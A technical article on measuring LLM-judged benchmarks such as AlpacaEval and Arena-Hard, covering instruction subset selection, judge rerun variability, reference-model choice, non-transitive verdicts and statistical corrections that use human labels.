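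Random sampling is not much worse than careful selection on AlpacaEval. If the verdicts have a standard deviation of 0.3, a plausible value for models that mostly lose to GPT-4 Turbo, 100 random instructions would give an average error of about 2.2 points. In the study's comparison, 200 random instructions matched 100 chosen ones with the combined estimator. Doubling a random sample from 100 to 200 reduces the error by 35%, by the formula for the full-set error, so careful selection reduced the error by roughly the same amount.

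The method saved more on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions, where random sampling needed more than 400 questions to match 100 chosen ones. On AlpacaEval, choosing the instructions saves 100 answers and 100 judged comparisons. At the prices used earlier, that is about $5, even for a model that reasons at length.

The study estimated the raw win rate, not the length-controlled one. The standard-error formulas don't apply to a chosen subset, so the researcher has to measure the subset's error on earlier models. That measurement is a good guide to the error on a new model only if the new model resembles the earlier ones.

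### Models unlike the earlier ones

In the toy example, suppose instruction 2 is a coding task and instructions 1, 3 and 4 are not. A coding specialist might score 0.9 on instruction 2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3 on the rest of its cluster, and 0.2 on both 5 and 6. Its true win rate is 40%, but the chosen pair gives 67%. The chosen pair would overrate every coding specialist in the same way. A random sample could also give a wrong estimate, but another draw would probably correct it.

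Polo and colleagues tested this on MMLU with 40 models specialised in fields such as code, biology and finance. Clusters based on raw scores did clearly worse on these than on ordinary models, while those based on IRT were only slightly affected. On AlpacaEval, they fitted the methods to the oldest quarter of the models and tested them on the next six months of releases, and the results were similar to their earlier ones. They still expect larger errors if capabilities rise rapidly or if a model fails simple questions while answering hard ones, so they recommend updating the subset regularly. AlpacaEval's leaderboard is frozen and its default judge has been retired, so a team would have to collect new verdicts to update the subset.

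*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) reports a harder test on 19 benchmarks where each answer is marked right or wrong. The researchers first split the models at random, as most earlier studies had done. Then they fitted each method to the weakest half of the models and tested it on the strongest 30%. The table shows the average error in points for some of the 11 methods.

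| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Similar models, 200 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| One question per cluster, weighted | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Combined estimator from *tinyBenchmarks* | 3.3 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Random sample, regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 1.5 | 11.1 |
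| Random sample, corrected average | 3.3 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

On similar models, the combined estimator with 50 questions was as accurate as a plain average over 100 random ones, halving the number of questions needed, as on AlpacaEval. On stronger models this advantage disappeared, and with 200 questions random sampling was clearly better. The newest models in *tinyBenchmarks* were not necessarily the strongest, which may be why that study found less of a problem.

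The regression learns from earlier models to predict a full score from results on a random sample. With 50 questions, it did better than the combined estimator on similar models, so most of the benefit seems to come from the prediction rather than the choice of questions. The regression had an error of 2.9 points with 50 questions, compared with 3.3 for a plain average over 100. This is one exception, in Zhang and colleagues' own averages, to their claim that random sampling with twice the data beats every method.

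The corrected average, called AIPW, uses predictions only to adjust for a sample that was unusually hard or easy. Suppose a model wins 46% of 100 randomly chosen AlpacaEval instructions, and the predictions average 48% on those instructions and 52% on the other 705. The sample appears to be about 4 points harder than the rest, so the method adds 4 × 705/805, or 3.5 points, and estimates 49.5%. If the predictions are too high by the same amount everywhere, the error cancels. If they are uninformative, the estimate stays close to the plain average. AIPW beat random sampling on 18 of the 19 benchmarks even for stronger models, although the gain was small. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) likewise reports that, on stronger models, every structured method except AIPW did worse than a random sample's average.

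Questions can also be chosen without using past scores. *Scales++* (2025) selects them by the cognitive demands they make. It used 0.25% of the questions in the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of tests with known answers, to predict scores on the whole leaderboard with an average error of 3.2 points.

### Choosing among random subsets

In *Random Is Almost Enough?*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) use random sampling but try to avoid unlucky draws. Their method, BestRand, draws 128 random subsets from a larger pool and keeps the one on which a few earlier models' average scores come closest to their averages over the whole pool.

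Across 70 benchmarks, the average error on text tests was 3.47 points for random sampling, 3.65 for *tinyBenchmarks* and 2.92 for BestRand. When the researchers chose the questions using older models and tested on newer ones, the errors were 2.01, 2.27 and 1.73. But each method had only five earlier models to learn from, very few for fitting IRT. With hundreds of models, the methods that learn from old scores improved, and BestRand was comparable to the best of these methods. AlpacaEval has stored verdicts on more than 100 models, so the five-model results probably understate how accurate IRT could be there.

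BestRand would be easy to try on AlpacaEval, since the stored verdicts could serve as the earlier models' scores. But Zhang and colleagues did not include AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard among their 70 benchmarks, and they used only tests scored for accuracy. The direct evidence on AlpacaEval therefore comes mainly from models released before early 2024.

A subset can rank two models correctly even when its scores are inaccurate, for example if it overrates both by 5 points. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) measured the smallest gap in full-benchmark score at which a subset ranks two models correctly at least 80% of the time. With ten questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, the gap was 6 points for Anchor Points, an earlier clustering method, and nearly 15 for the other methods. By about 250 questions, random sampling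 was competitive and every method could rank models that were 2 points apart.

Careful selection therefore helped most when the subset was too small to compare similar models. Among 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters, half of the pairs were within 5 points of each other on MMLU-Pro, and no method could reliably rank such pairs with 25 questions. Anchor Points became the worst method at 1,000 questions. Nearly half of its clusters then contained a single question, while the largest tenth of the clusters contained half of the benchmark, so a few questions had to represent many others.

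### Adaptive selection

A computerised exam can choose each question based on the answers so far. Polo and colleagues tried this with item response theory (IRT) and got better estimates on MMLU, but their program took more than five minutes to run.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, adapt the subset to each new model in a single step. Every new model first answers the same ten questions. The program finds the earlier models with the most similar results and uses only their scores to cluster the benchmark's questions and choose the remaining 10 to 30. On five benchmarks, the average error was 31.4% lower than that of the best competing method. With 20 questions, the error on HellaSwag fell from 6.0 to 2.0 points, but on POPE, which tests whether models describe objects that aren't in an image, it fell only from 3.8 to 3.6.

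Yuan and colleagues split the models at random, so their test doesn't show whether the method works on models stronger than all the earlier ones. If no earlier model resembles the new one, the ten shared questions can't identify a good match. Adaptive selection also gives two new models mostly different instructions, so less of the sampling error cancels when a team compares them. A shared random subset could be better for comparing two checkpoints of one model, even if its estimate of each win rate is less accurate.

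### Copying the judge's errors

These studies all judge a subset by how well it reproduces the full benchmark's score. On AlpacaEval, that score includes the judge's biases. If the judge favours long answers, wordy earlier models will have won more often, and IRT may treat wordiness as an ability. A subset that reproduced the full score exactly would still have put Gemini 1.5 Flash almost 18 points ahead of Llama 3.1 405B, although Arena voters ranked Llama higher. The fitted values also apply to only one judge and one reference model.

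Nor can a subset remove the sampling error of the 805 instructions themselves, even if it predicts the full-set score exactly.

### Choosing instructions that separate models

A researcher may care more about telling models apart than about reproducing the full-set score. AlpacaEval's developers tested how well each of their five instruction sources does this. They took 80 instructions from each source, so that differences in size would not affect the comparison, and ran a paired t-test on every pair of models. Self-Instruct separated the models least, and the developers suggested it could be removed. They did not establish why it performed worst, and the analysis covers only version 1.0.

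Self-Instruct supplies 252 of the 805 instructions, so removing it would change what the benchmark measures. If a model wins 60% of the comparisons on Self-Instruct and 50% on the rest, removing Self-Instruct would lower its overall win rate from 53% to 50%. Instructions that most models handle equally well may also be common in real use. If so, a test without them would exaggerate how much the choice of model matters to users.

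The developers warn that statistical power doesn't guarantee that the better model ranks higher. An unnatural set of instructions could favor the small Alpaca model over a better one with great statistical confidence. The developers also warn that people may select data to support the result they want.

This can happen without any intent to cheat. Suppose two models are equally good, and a team compares them on 80 instructions from each source, with σ = 0.5 and a correlation of 0.5 between their verdicts. On the source where the team's own model does best, it will lead by about 6.5 points on average, by chance. It also has a 12% chance of a statistically significant lead on at least one source. A team can avoid this by choosing the instructions before it sees any verdicts on the models it wants to compare.

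## Changing the judge or the reference model while answers stay fixed

A model's win rate can change even when the instructions and its answers stay the same. The judge may return a different verdict when it runs again, and researchers may rewrite its prompt, use another judge or replace the reference model. Keeping the answers fixed lets researchers measure how much each change affects the win rate.

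### Running the same judge again

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 repeatedly compare the same answers from GPT-4.1 mini, the evaluated model, and o3-mini, the reference, to the 500 hard prompts in Arena-Hard's second version. Yorke chose this pair because the published win rate between them was close to 50%. Yorke kept the judge's version fixed and set its temperature to zero, which many researchers assume makes verdicts repeatable.

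GPT-4.1 compared the answers in both orders, each time giving one of five verdicts from a clear loss to a clear win for GPT-4.1 mini. Yorke coded the verdicts from −2 to 2 and averaged the two scores. A positive average counted as a win, a negative average as a loss, and zero as a tie.

Three runs of the default setup gave scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100. On average, 21.2% of the instructions changed outcome between any two runs. Most changes were between a tie and a win or loss, and only 2.0% of instructions went from a win to a loss or the reverse. Close calls changed most often, with 43% of outcomes changing when the average verdict in a separate run was zero and about 5% when it was 1.5 or 2 in either direction.

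The scoring rule accounts for a little of this. If the judge declares a tie in one order and a slight preference in the other, the average is half a point, which counts as a win or a loss. Treating these cases as ties lowers the rate from 21.2% to 19.3%.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) found less variation. Four judges at temperature zero compared ten models' answers with those of a fixed reference model, and made each comparison ten times. Three of the judges finished AlpacaEval's instructions. On these, two runs of the same judge gave different verdicts in 0.24% of comparisons for Claude Haiku 4.5, 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The true rates may be higher, because the cloud service could have returned some stored replies instead of running the judge again.

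Yorke suggests that the output format may be the main reason for the higher rate, because verdicts changed much less often when GPT-4.1 gave no reasoning. But Ayyagari's judges also gave reasoning before their verdicts, so it seems more likely that the higher rate comes from the closely matched pair of models and from combining two verdicts into one outcome.

AlpacaEval 2.0 records each verdict as a probability, so small changes in the judge affect the win rate less. If a verdict moves from 0.52 to 0.48, the preferred answer changes but the win rate hardly does. The program reuses its stored verdicts, so scoring the same answers again doesn't reveal any randomness in the judge.

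### Why the score hardly moves

Between the first two runs of Yorke's default setup, 105 instructions changed outcome, 56 in favour of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 in favour of o3-mini. If each change was a single step between a tie and a win or loss, worth half a win, the seven extra changes towards GPT-4.1 mini would move the score by 7 × 0.5 / 497, or 0.7 points (497 instructions had complete verdicts). If all 105 had gone the same way, the score would have moved by 10.6 points. The measured difference was larger than 0.7, at 1.2 points, partly because the score also counts changes between slight and clear preferences.

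Even a one-point change can matter when models' scores are close. Yorke ranked GPT-4.1 mini against 27 other models, using Arena-Hard's scoring method and its published verdicts on those models. The three identical runs placed it 11th, 7th and 11th of 28. Its rank varied because several models were within about two points of each other.

Adding instructions would usually do more to separate models than repeating the judging. Ayyagari checked whether each model in the AlpacaEval ranking was reliably ahead of the next. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, four of the nine neighbouring pairs were too close to separate. Averaging the ten runs removed most of the judge's randomness but still left four pairs too close, mainly because of sampling error from the limited number of instructions.

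### When single verdicts matter

The changes cancel out only in an average. If a team had used Yorke's first two runs to list the instructions on which its model did worse than before, the list would have had 49 entries, even though the model's answers were identical.

Yorke expects similar trouble wherever people use verdicts one at a time, for example as preference labels for training or as flags for a safety review, but the study did not test this. Training may be less vulnerable because random errors in thousands of labels can partly cancel, whereas a safety reviewer acts on each flag.

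A few of Yorke's instructions had answers that could be checked. In one programming task, GPT-4.1 mini's code failed all three examples in the instruction and o3-mini's passed them. In an earlier experiment in May, the default judge gave the failing code a decisive win, but a repeat in August gave the opposite verdict. This one case can't show how often such errors happen. On three other instructions, both answers passed the checks, and the judge's choice of winner depended on its setup.

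Running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict might reduce the instability, but Yorke didn't try it.

### Changing the judge's prompt

Yorke also varied three parts of the judge's prompt, which gave eight setups. The criteria were either Arena-Hard's own or a version that put accuracy first. The judge either reasoned before its verdict or returned only a label. The prompt either omitted any description of the task or described it as coding assistance.

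Some outcomes would have changed on a rerun even with the same prompt wording, so Yorke subtracted the average rate at which the two setups disagreed with their own reruns. The label-only prompt produced a different outcome from the default setup in 41.6% of cases. The default setup disagreed with its own reruns in 21.2% of cases and the label-only setup in 5.6%, so the excess was 41.6 − (21.2 + 5.6)/2 = 28.2 percentage points.

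| Change to the default prompt | Change in score | Outcomes changed (%) | Changed on rerun of new setup (%) | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding description | +0.47 | 23.3 | 17.7 | 3.8 |
| Accuracy first | −0.49 | 26.9 | 19.3 | 6.7 |
| Accuracy first, coding description | −0.35 | 28.2 | 19.3 | 7.9 |
| Label only | −4.09 | 41.6 | 5.6 | 28.2 |
| Label only, coding description | −3.52 | 37.7 | 7.0 | 23.6 |
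| Accuracy first, label only | −3.96 | 46.6 | 2.0 | 35.0 |
| All three changes | −3.71 | 44.3 | 3.4 | 32.0 |

The accuracy-first criteria changed more than a quarter of the outcomes but moved the score by only half a point, so the scores alone don't show how often the two sets of criteria led to different outcomes.

Most of the verdicts that changed under the label-only prompt became ties. Ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of outcomes, and GPT-4.1 mini's small lead disappeared. This setup was far more repeatable than the default, but that doesn't make it better, since a judge that always declared a tie would be perfectly repeatable. The prompt also left out the steps in which the judge writes its own answer and corrects mistakes, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

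The coding description matched 253 of the 500 instructions, and the rest were maths problems. Its excess was 5.5 points on the maths problems and 2.2 on the coding problems, where the 95% interval included zero. A correct description of the task may therefore have no effect.

Only 26% of the instructions kept the same outcome across all 17 runs of the eight setups. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which prompt gives the best verdicts. The numbers would also probably be lower for two models further apart in quality.

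### Replacing the judge

In May, Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with two other judges under the default prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the score by only 0.18 points but changed 38.3% of the outcomes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered the score by 4.0 points and changed 35.0% of them.

Weighted kappa was 0.76 between reruns of GPT-4.1, 0.55 between GPT-4.1 and Claude, 0.48 between Claude and Gemini, and 0.44 between GPT-4.1 and Gemini. Because GPT-4.1's judgements vary between reruns, noise alone would keep it from matching another judge perfectly. If Gemini is as noisy as GPT-4.1 and kappa behaves like a correlation, a rough correction for noise raises their agreement to 0.435/0.763, or about 0.57. That is still well below 1, so the two judges also seem to differ systematically in which answers they choose.

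Rankings of models again changed less than single verdicts. In Ayyagari's study, three judges completed AlpacaEval, and Kendall's tau between their rankings of the ten models was 0.87 to 0.96, so changing the judge reversed only one to three of the 45 pairs of models. On Arena-Hard, some changes of judge reversed 13 pairs, but an output limit had cut off some answers, and the judges may have treated these differently.

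### Trying 22 reference models

Changing the reference model can reorder a leaderboard even when the judge and prompt stay the same. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured this with 22 models on the 750 instructions in Arena-Hard's second version, of which 500 are hard instructions and 250 are for creative writing. Five judges compared all 231 pairs of models on every instruction, making 866,250 comparisons. The researchers could then see what ranking each model would have produced as the reference.

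The table shows Kendall's tau between these rankings and Chatbot Arena's human ranking. (The values come from the paper's detailed results, and its summary gives slightly different ones.)

| Judge | Best reference | Tau with best reference | Tau with o3, the worst reference | Tau when all pairs are compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3 32B | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Gemma 3 27B | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
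| GPT-OSS 20B | Qwen3 32B or Gemma 3 27B | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 235B | QwQ 32B | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 235B | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.33 |

OpenAI's o3 was the strongest of the 22 models but the worst reference for all five judges. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, 21% of the pairs came out in the opposite order to people's when the best reference was used, and 34% did when o3 was used.

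The results for the best references are less certain. For every judge, the best reference agreed with people more than comparing all pairs did, although it used only a small part of the same verdicts. This is probably luck, since the best of 22 results will look good even if most references are about equally good. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the average reference had a tau of 0.48, almost the same as comparing all pairs.

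A typical change of judge matters at least as much as a typical change of reference, since the standard deviation is about 0.07 across judges and between 0.04 and 0.07 across references. Choosing o3 is much worse than a typical change. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the choice of reference matters as much as the choice of judge, or more, but they compare the gap between the best and worst of 22 references with the same gap for only five judges. Standard deviations are a fairer comparison because a range tends to grow with the number of options.

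### Why the strongest and weakest models make poor references

An instruction helps show which of two models is better only if they get different verdicts against the reference. A very strong reference beats nearly every model and a very weak one loses to nearly every model, so with either one, models often get the same verdict.

With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, o3 beat all the other models on about 500 of the 750 instructions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that, averaged over all pairs of evaluated models, 45% of comparisons were informative with o3 as the reference and 51% with Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest models. The highest share was 61%, with o3-mini. The shares were this high only because the judge also distinguished slight losses from clear ones. If it had only named winners, at most about 17% of the comparisons with o3 could have been informative.

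References with a higher share also gave rankings closer to the ranking from all pairs, and the share explained about 59% of the variation in that agreement. It predicts agreement with people less reliably. With o3-mini as the reference, the tau with Arena's ranking was 0.49, barely above average. An informative reference helps reveal the judge's preferences, but these may still differ from people's.

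The evidence against weak references is also more mixed than the evidence against o3. With three of the judges, Llama 4 Maverick was among the worst references for reproducing the ranking from all pairs, but with both GPT-OSS judges it was better than average. The judges didn't all rank the models in the same order, so Maverick may not have ranked equally low with each of them.

### How many instructions a comparison takes

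Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many instructions it takes to show that one model is better than another, using a sign test. The test ignores every instruction on which the two models get the same verdict and counts how often each does better on the rest. If the better model leads on a share q of the informative comparisons, the number needed is

n = [(1.645 · 0.5 + 0.842 · √(q(1 − q))) / (q − 0.5)]²

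The value 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided 5% significance level, and 0.842 to 80% statistical power. For a 55–45 split, the numerator is 0.822 + 0.419 = 1.241. Dividing by 0.05 and squaring gives 617 informative comparisons. If 61% of comparisons are informative, the test needs 617/0.61, or 1,012 instructions. If 45% are, it needs 1,372.

| Split of informative comparisons | Informative comparisons needed | Instructions needed if 61% are informative | Instructions needed if 45% are informative |
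|---|---|---|---|
| 55–45 | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60–40 | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65–35 | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70–30 | 37 | 61 | 83 |
| 75–25 | 23 | 38 | 52 |

Arena-Hard's 750 instructions are therefore enough to detect a 60–40 split but not a 55–45 one, even with the most informative reference. A two-sided test, which doesn't assume which model is better, would need 1,284 instructions with that reference and 1,740 with o3.

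The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the size of each difference as well as its direction, needs fewer instructions than the sign test. In a simulation by Don-Yehiya and colleagues with an average reference, the sign test needed 1,143 instructions and the Wilcoxon test needed 930, which is still more than Arena-Hard has.

### AlpacaEval's ageing reference

AlpacaEval 2.0 compares every model with GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023. Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated their experiment on AlpacaEval's instructions with 11 older models. A preview release of GPT-4 Turbo, apparently the one AlpacaEval uses, was the second-worst reference. Using it reversed the order of six of the 55 model pairs relative to the ranking based on comparisons between all pairs. Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B each reversed one, and Falcon 40B, a much weaker model, reversed 11.

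GPT-4 Turbo was probably too strong to be a good reference for those models, but it can be too weak for newer ones. When Ayyagari used Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge and adjusted for length, Gemini 2.5 Flash won 86.3% of its comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, and the smaller Flash-Lite won 85.4%. Both are inexpensive models from 2025, and stronger ones released since then probably win more often.

The Bradley–Terry model shows what this costs. Let p_A and p_B be two models' win rates against the reference. If the verdicts are independent, the odds that an informative comparison favours A are

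p_A(1 − p_B) / [p_B(1 − p_A)] = e^(β_A − β_B)

The reference's own strength cancels out. A poor reference therefore leaves the split between two models unchanged but makes fewer comparisons informative. If both models have a win rate near p and each verdict is a win or a loss, the informative share is about 2p(1 − p). A 55–45 split then requires the following:

| Both models' win rate against the reference | Informative share | Instructions needed |
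|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | about 1,230 |
| 75% | 38% | about 1,650 |
| 86% | 24% | about 2,560 |
| 95% | 9.5% | about 6,500 |

For two models that both win 86% of the time, AlpacaEval's 805 instructions would give about 194 informative comparisons, less than a third of the 617 needed. AlpacaEval 2.0's probabilities contain some information that wins and losses don't, but verdicts of 0.98 and 0.99 are still weak evidence of which answer is better.

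The old reference remains usable for weaker models. In Ayyagari's study, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick each won about 39% of their comparisons with it. But some researchers have already replaced it. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* compares every model with both GPT-4o and an older GPT-4 release. The small models in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) all scored poorly against GPT-4 Turbo, so the researchers compared them with the model from which preference training had started.

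Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend using a natural baseline like this where one exists. For a leaderboard, they suggest a reference from the middle of the models being ranked, which has to be replaced as models improve. A small trial can identify the worst candidates. With ten instructions and at least three evaluated models, the estimated informative shares had a correlation of 0.87 or more with the shares on the full benchmark. But win rates against a new reference can't be compared with the old ones, and AlpacaEval's stored answers include none from models released in 2025 or 2026 that could serve as a stronger reference.

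### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Ranking models through a reference assumes that preferences are transitive. If A beats the reference and the reference beats B, then A should beat B. This can fail even when the judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose that three answers rank as follows on three criteria, and the judge prefers whichever answer is better on two of them:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
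|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Completeness | C | A | B |

Model A beats model B on accuracy and completeness, B beats model C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and completeness. With A as the reference, C wins and B loses, so the ranking is C, A, B. The ranking is A, B, C with B as the reference, and B, C, A with C as the reference. Each model comes first with one of the references.

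*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) looked for non-transitive verdicts on AlpacaEval's instructions. GPT-4 Turbo judged each pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers averaged the two probabilities, counting an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie. Verdicts were non-transitive on 4.0% of the instructions for three models far apart in quality and on 8.5% for three similar models. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge, the rate was 21% to 23%.

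Many of these cases are mild, because the count includes combinations such as A beating B, B beating C, and A tying with C. Without the tie rule, the rates for GPT-4 Turbo fell to between 0.25% and 2.9%. Position bias was also a major factor. For the three similar models, swapping the answers changed which model the judge preferred in at least one comparison on 67 of the 68 non-transitive instructions. Conflicting criteria, as in the example above, may therefore be a rare cause.

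Asking the judge to reason first made it less sensitive to position, but raised the number of instructions with non-transitive preferences from 68 to 153 of 805. In Yorke's study, more outcomes also changed on repeated runs when the setup included reasoning. Perhaps a judge that writes out its reasons emphasises different criteria each time, though neither study tested this.

### Does averaging solve the problem?

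Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge that judges violate transitivity on single instructions, but argue that averaging hundreds of verdicts makes the ranking a usable approximation. This argument is sound if cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A are as common as cycles in the opposite direction, because their effects on the win rates then cancel. They don't cancel if most cycles run the same way, for example because one model is always the most complete and another always the clearest.

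Xu and colleagues' results mostly support the reply. Among 20 models, they found no cycle in the average win rates when the judge saw each pair of answers in both orders. When the judge saw each pair only once, in a random order, which is closer to AlpacaEval's normal procedure, they found one in which Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, Yi beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude beat Qwen.

Small inconsistencies remained even with both orders. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o tied at 50%, and GPT-4o won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 Turbo should therefore also have won 68% against Claude, but it won 72%. When each of the 20 models served as the reference in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings. This figure exaggerates the instability, because when two neighbouring models swap places, both count as having moved.

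*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, by Gupta and Kumar, reports an average violation rate of only 0.8% to 4.1% on a summarisation dataset, yet 33% to 67% of the documents had at least one cycle. A low average rate can produce this many because ten summaries of a document form 120 groups of three. If each group had an independent 1% chance of a cycle, about 70% of the documents would contain one. The result is a warning for people who rank several answers to one request, but it doesn't refute the argument about averages.

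Cycles also have a limited effect on win rates. Changing one verdict is enough to break a cycle of three, so if 2.9% of the instructions had strict cycles that all ran in the same direction, they would distort the gap between two models' win rates by at most about three points. This could reverse the ranking of close competitors but not of models ten points apart.

Some cycles may come from comparisons that people also disagree on. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed the preferences that caused non-transitivity from a judge's training data, which reduced the judge's non-transitivity on AlpacaEval by 13.8%. Human annotators agreed with each other on only 34.4% of the discarded data, compared with 52.6% of the rest.

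Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every pair of models and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results. With length control, this raised Kendall's tau with Chatbot Arena from 0.82 to 0.86, which means that 13 of the 190 model pairs were in reversed order instead of 17. The improvement may come partly from the larger number of verdicts, since each model had 19 opponents instead of one. Matching each new model only with opponents of similar strength worked almost as well, and adding one to a leaderboard of 20 this way takes five comparisons per instruction instead of 19.

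A team that only wants to know which of two models is better doesn't need a reference. The judge can compare their answers directly, which takes 805 verdicts on AlpacaEval instead of 1,610 and doesn't assume transitivity. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the direct comparison has the same 55–45 split as the informative comparisons through a reference. If the judge always names a winner, every instruction is informative, and 617 are enough.

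## Combining a few human labels with many judge labels

Better instructions and a better reference model make a win rate more precise, but measuring how far it is from the win rate people would give requires human labels. Labelling a whole benchmark by hand is expensive, so researchers have worked out how to combine human labels on a few instructions with the judge's verdicts on all of them.

### Why more verdicts can't replace human labels

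Let the judge's bias be the average difference between its win rate and people's. The expected squared error of a judge-only win rate is then

expected squared error = bias² + σ²/n

Judging more instructions reduces only the second term. With a bias of 4 points and yes-or-no verdicts near 50%, the typical error for 200 instructions is √(16 + 12.5), or 5.3 points. For all 805, it is 4.4 points. Judging four times as many instructions therefore removes less than a fifth of the error, and the bias keeps the error from falling below 4 points however many verdicts are collected.

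Human labels on randomly chosen instructions don't have this bias as a measure of what people prefer. About 131 of them are as accurate as the judge's 805 verdicts, and 157 are more accurate than any number of judge verdicts.

Adding judges helps only if they make different errors. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that correlated errors can leave a panel of judges with few effective votes.

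### Correcting for known error rates

Random errors pull win rates towards the middle. If the error rates are known, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening can reverse this:

p = (observed win rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is how often the judge picks the evaluated model when people prefer it, and specificity is how often it picks the reference model when people prefer that. If both are 0.75, an observed win rate of 60% gives a corrected win rate of (0.60 + 0.75 − 1)/0.5, or 70%. Dividing by 0.5 also doubles the sampling error, from 1.7 to 3.5 points with 805 instructions. The denominator is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, so the correction gets less precise as the judge gets worse.

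In practice the two rates have to come from human labels, which adds more error. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the variance of the corrected win rate as

[w(1 − w)/n + (1 − p)² · q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + p² · q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

Here w is the observed win rate on n instructions, and p is the corrected win rate. The sensitivity q₁ comes from m₁ labelled instructions on which people preferred the evaluated model, and the specificity q₀ comes from m₀ labelled instructions on which they preferred the reference.

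In the example above, 200 random human labels would include about 140 wins and 60 losses. The corrected win rate would have a standard error of 7.0 points, compared with 3.2 points for the average of the 200 labels. The correction does worse because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's accuracy, not to estimate the win rate directly.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats the plain average. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, even with unlimited judge verdicts. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough for estimating GPT-4's win rate. The two results involve different models and human labels, so they don't show which benchmark is easier to judge in general.

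In simulations, ordinary 95% intervals around the judge's raw win rate almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals did about 95% of the time. On Arena votes for six models, with a tenth of the votes used to estimate the error rates, the corrected intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

Lee and colleagues also checked how often each method put the six models in exactly the voters' order.

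| Judge | Votes used for correction (%) | Correct order, raw (%) | Correct order, corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 0 | 37 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 86 | 46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40 | 61 | 75 |

The correction helped the two judges whose raw rankings were nearly always wrong. GPT-4.1 already ranked the models well, so correcting it with few labels mostly added noise. (Its raw result is lower in the last row presumably because fewer battles were left for the ranking.)

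### When error rates differ between models

A team needs fewer human labels if it estimates the judge's error rates once and uses them for every model. This works only if the error rates are the same for every model. In the earlier example of a judge biased toward one model's style, true win rates of 60% and 50% were measured as 54% and 60%. Correcting each model with its own error rates restores the true values. If the team instead uses the first model's sensitivity and specificity of 0.7 for both, the second model's corrected win rate is (0.60 + 0.7 − 1)/0.4, or 75%, and its false lead grows from 6 points to 15.

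The same thing happened with real data in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), which had judges mark answers to MMLU-Pro's biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows the difference estimated with Mistral Large as judge.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
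| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the raw error much larger and still gave an interval that excluded zero. Using separate rates avoided this false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. Only prediction-powered inference, explained below, got the direction right, but its interval also missed the true value. The miss could be due to an unlucky sample of questions, because with a judge this poor the method relies mostly on the human labels.

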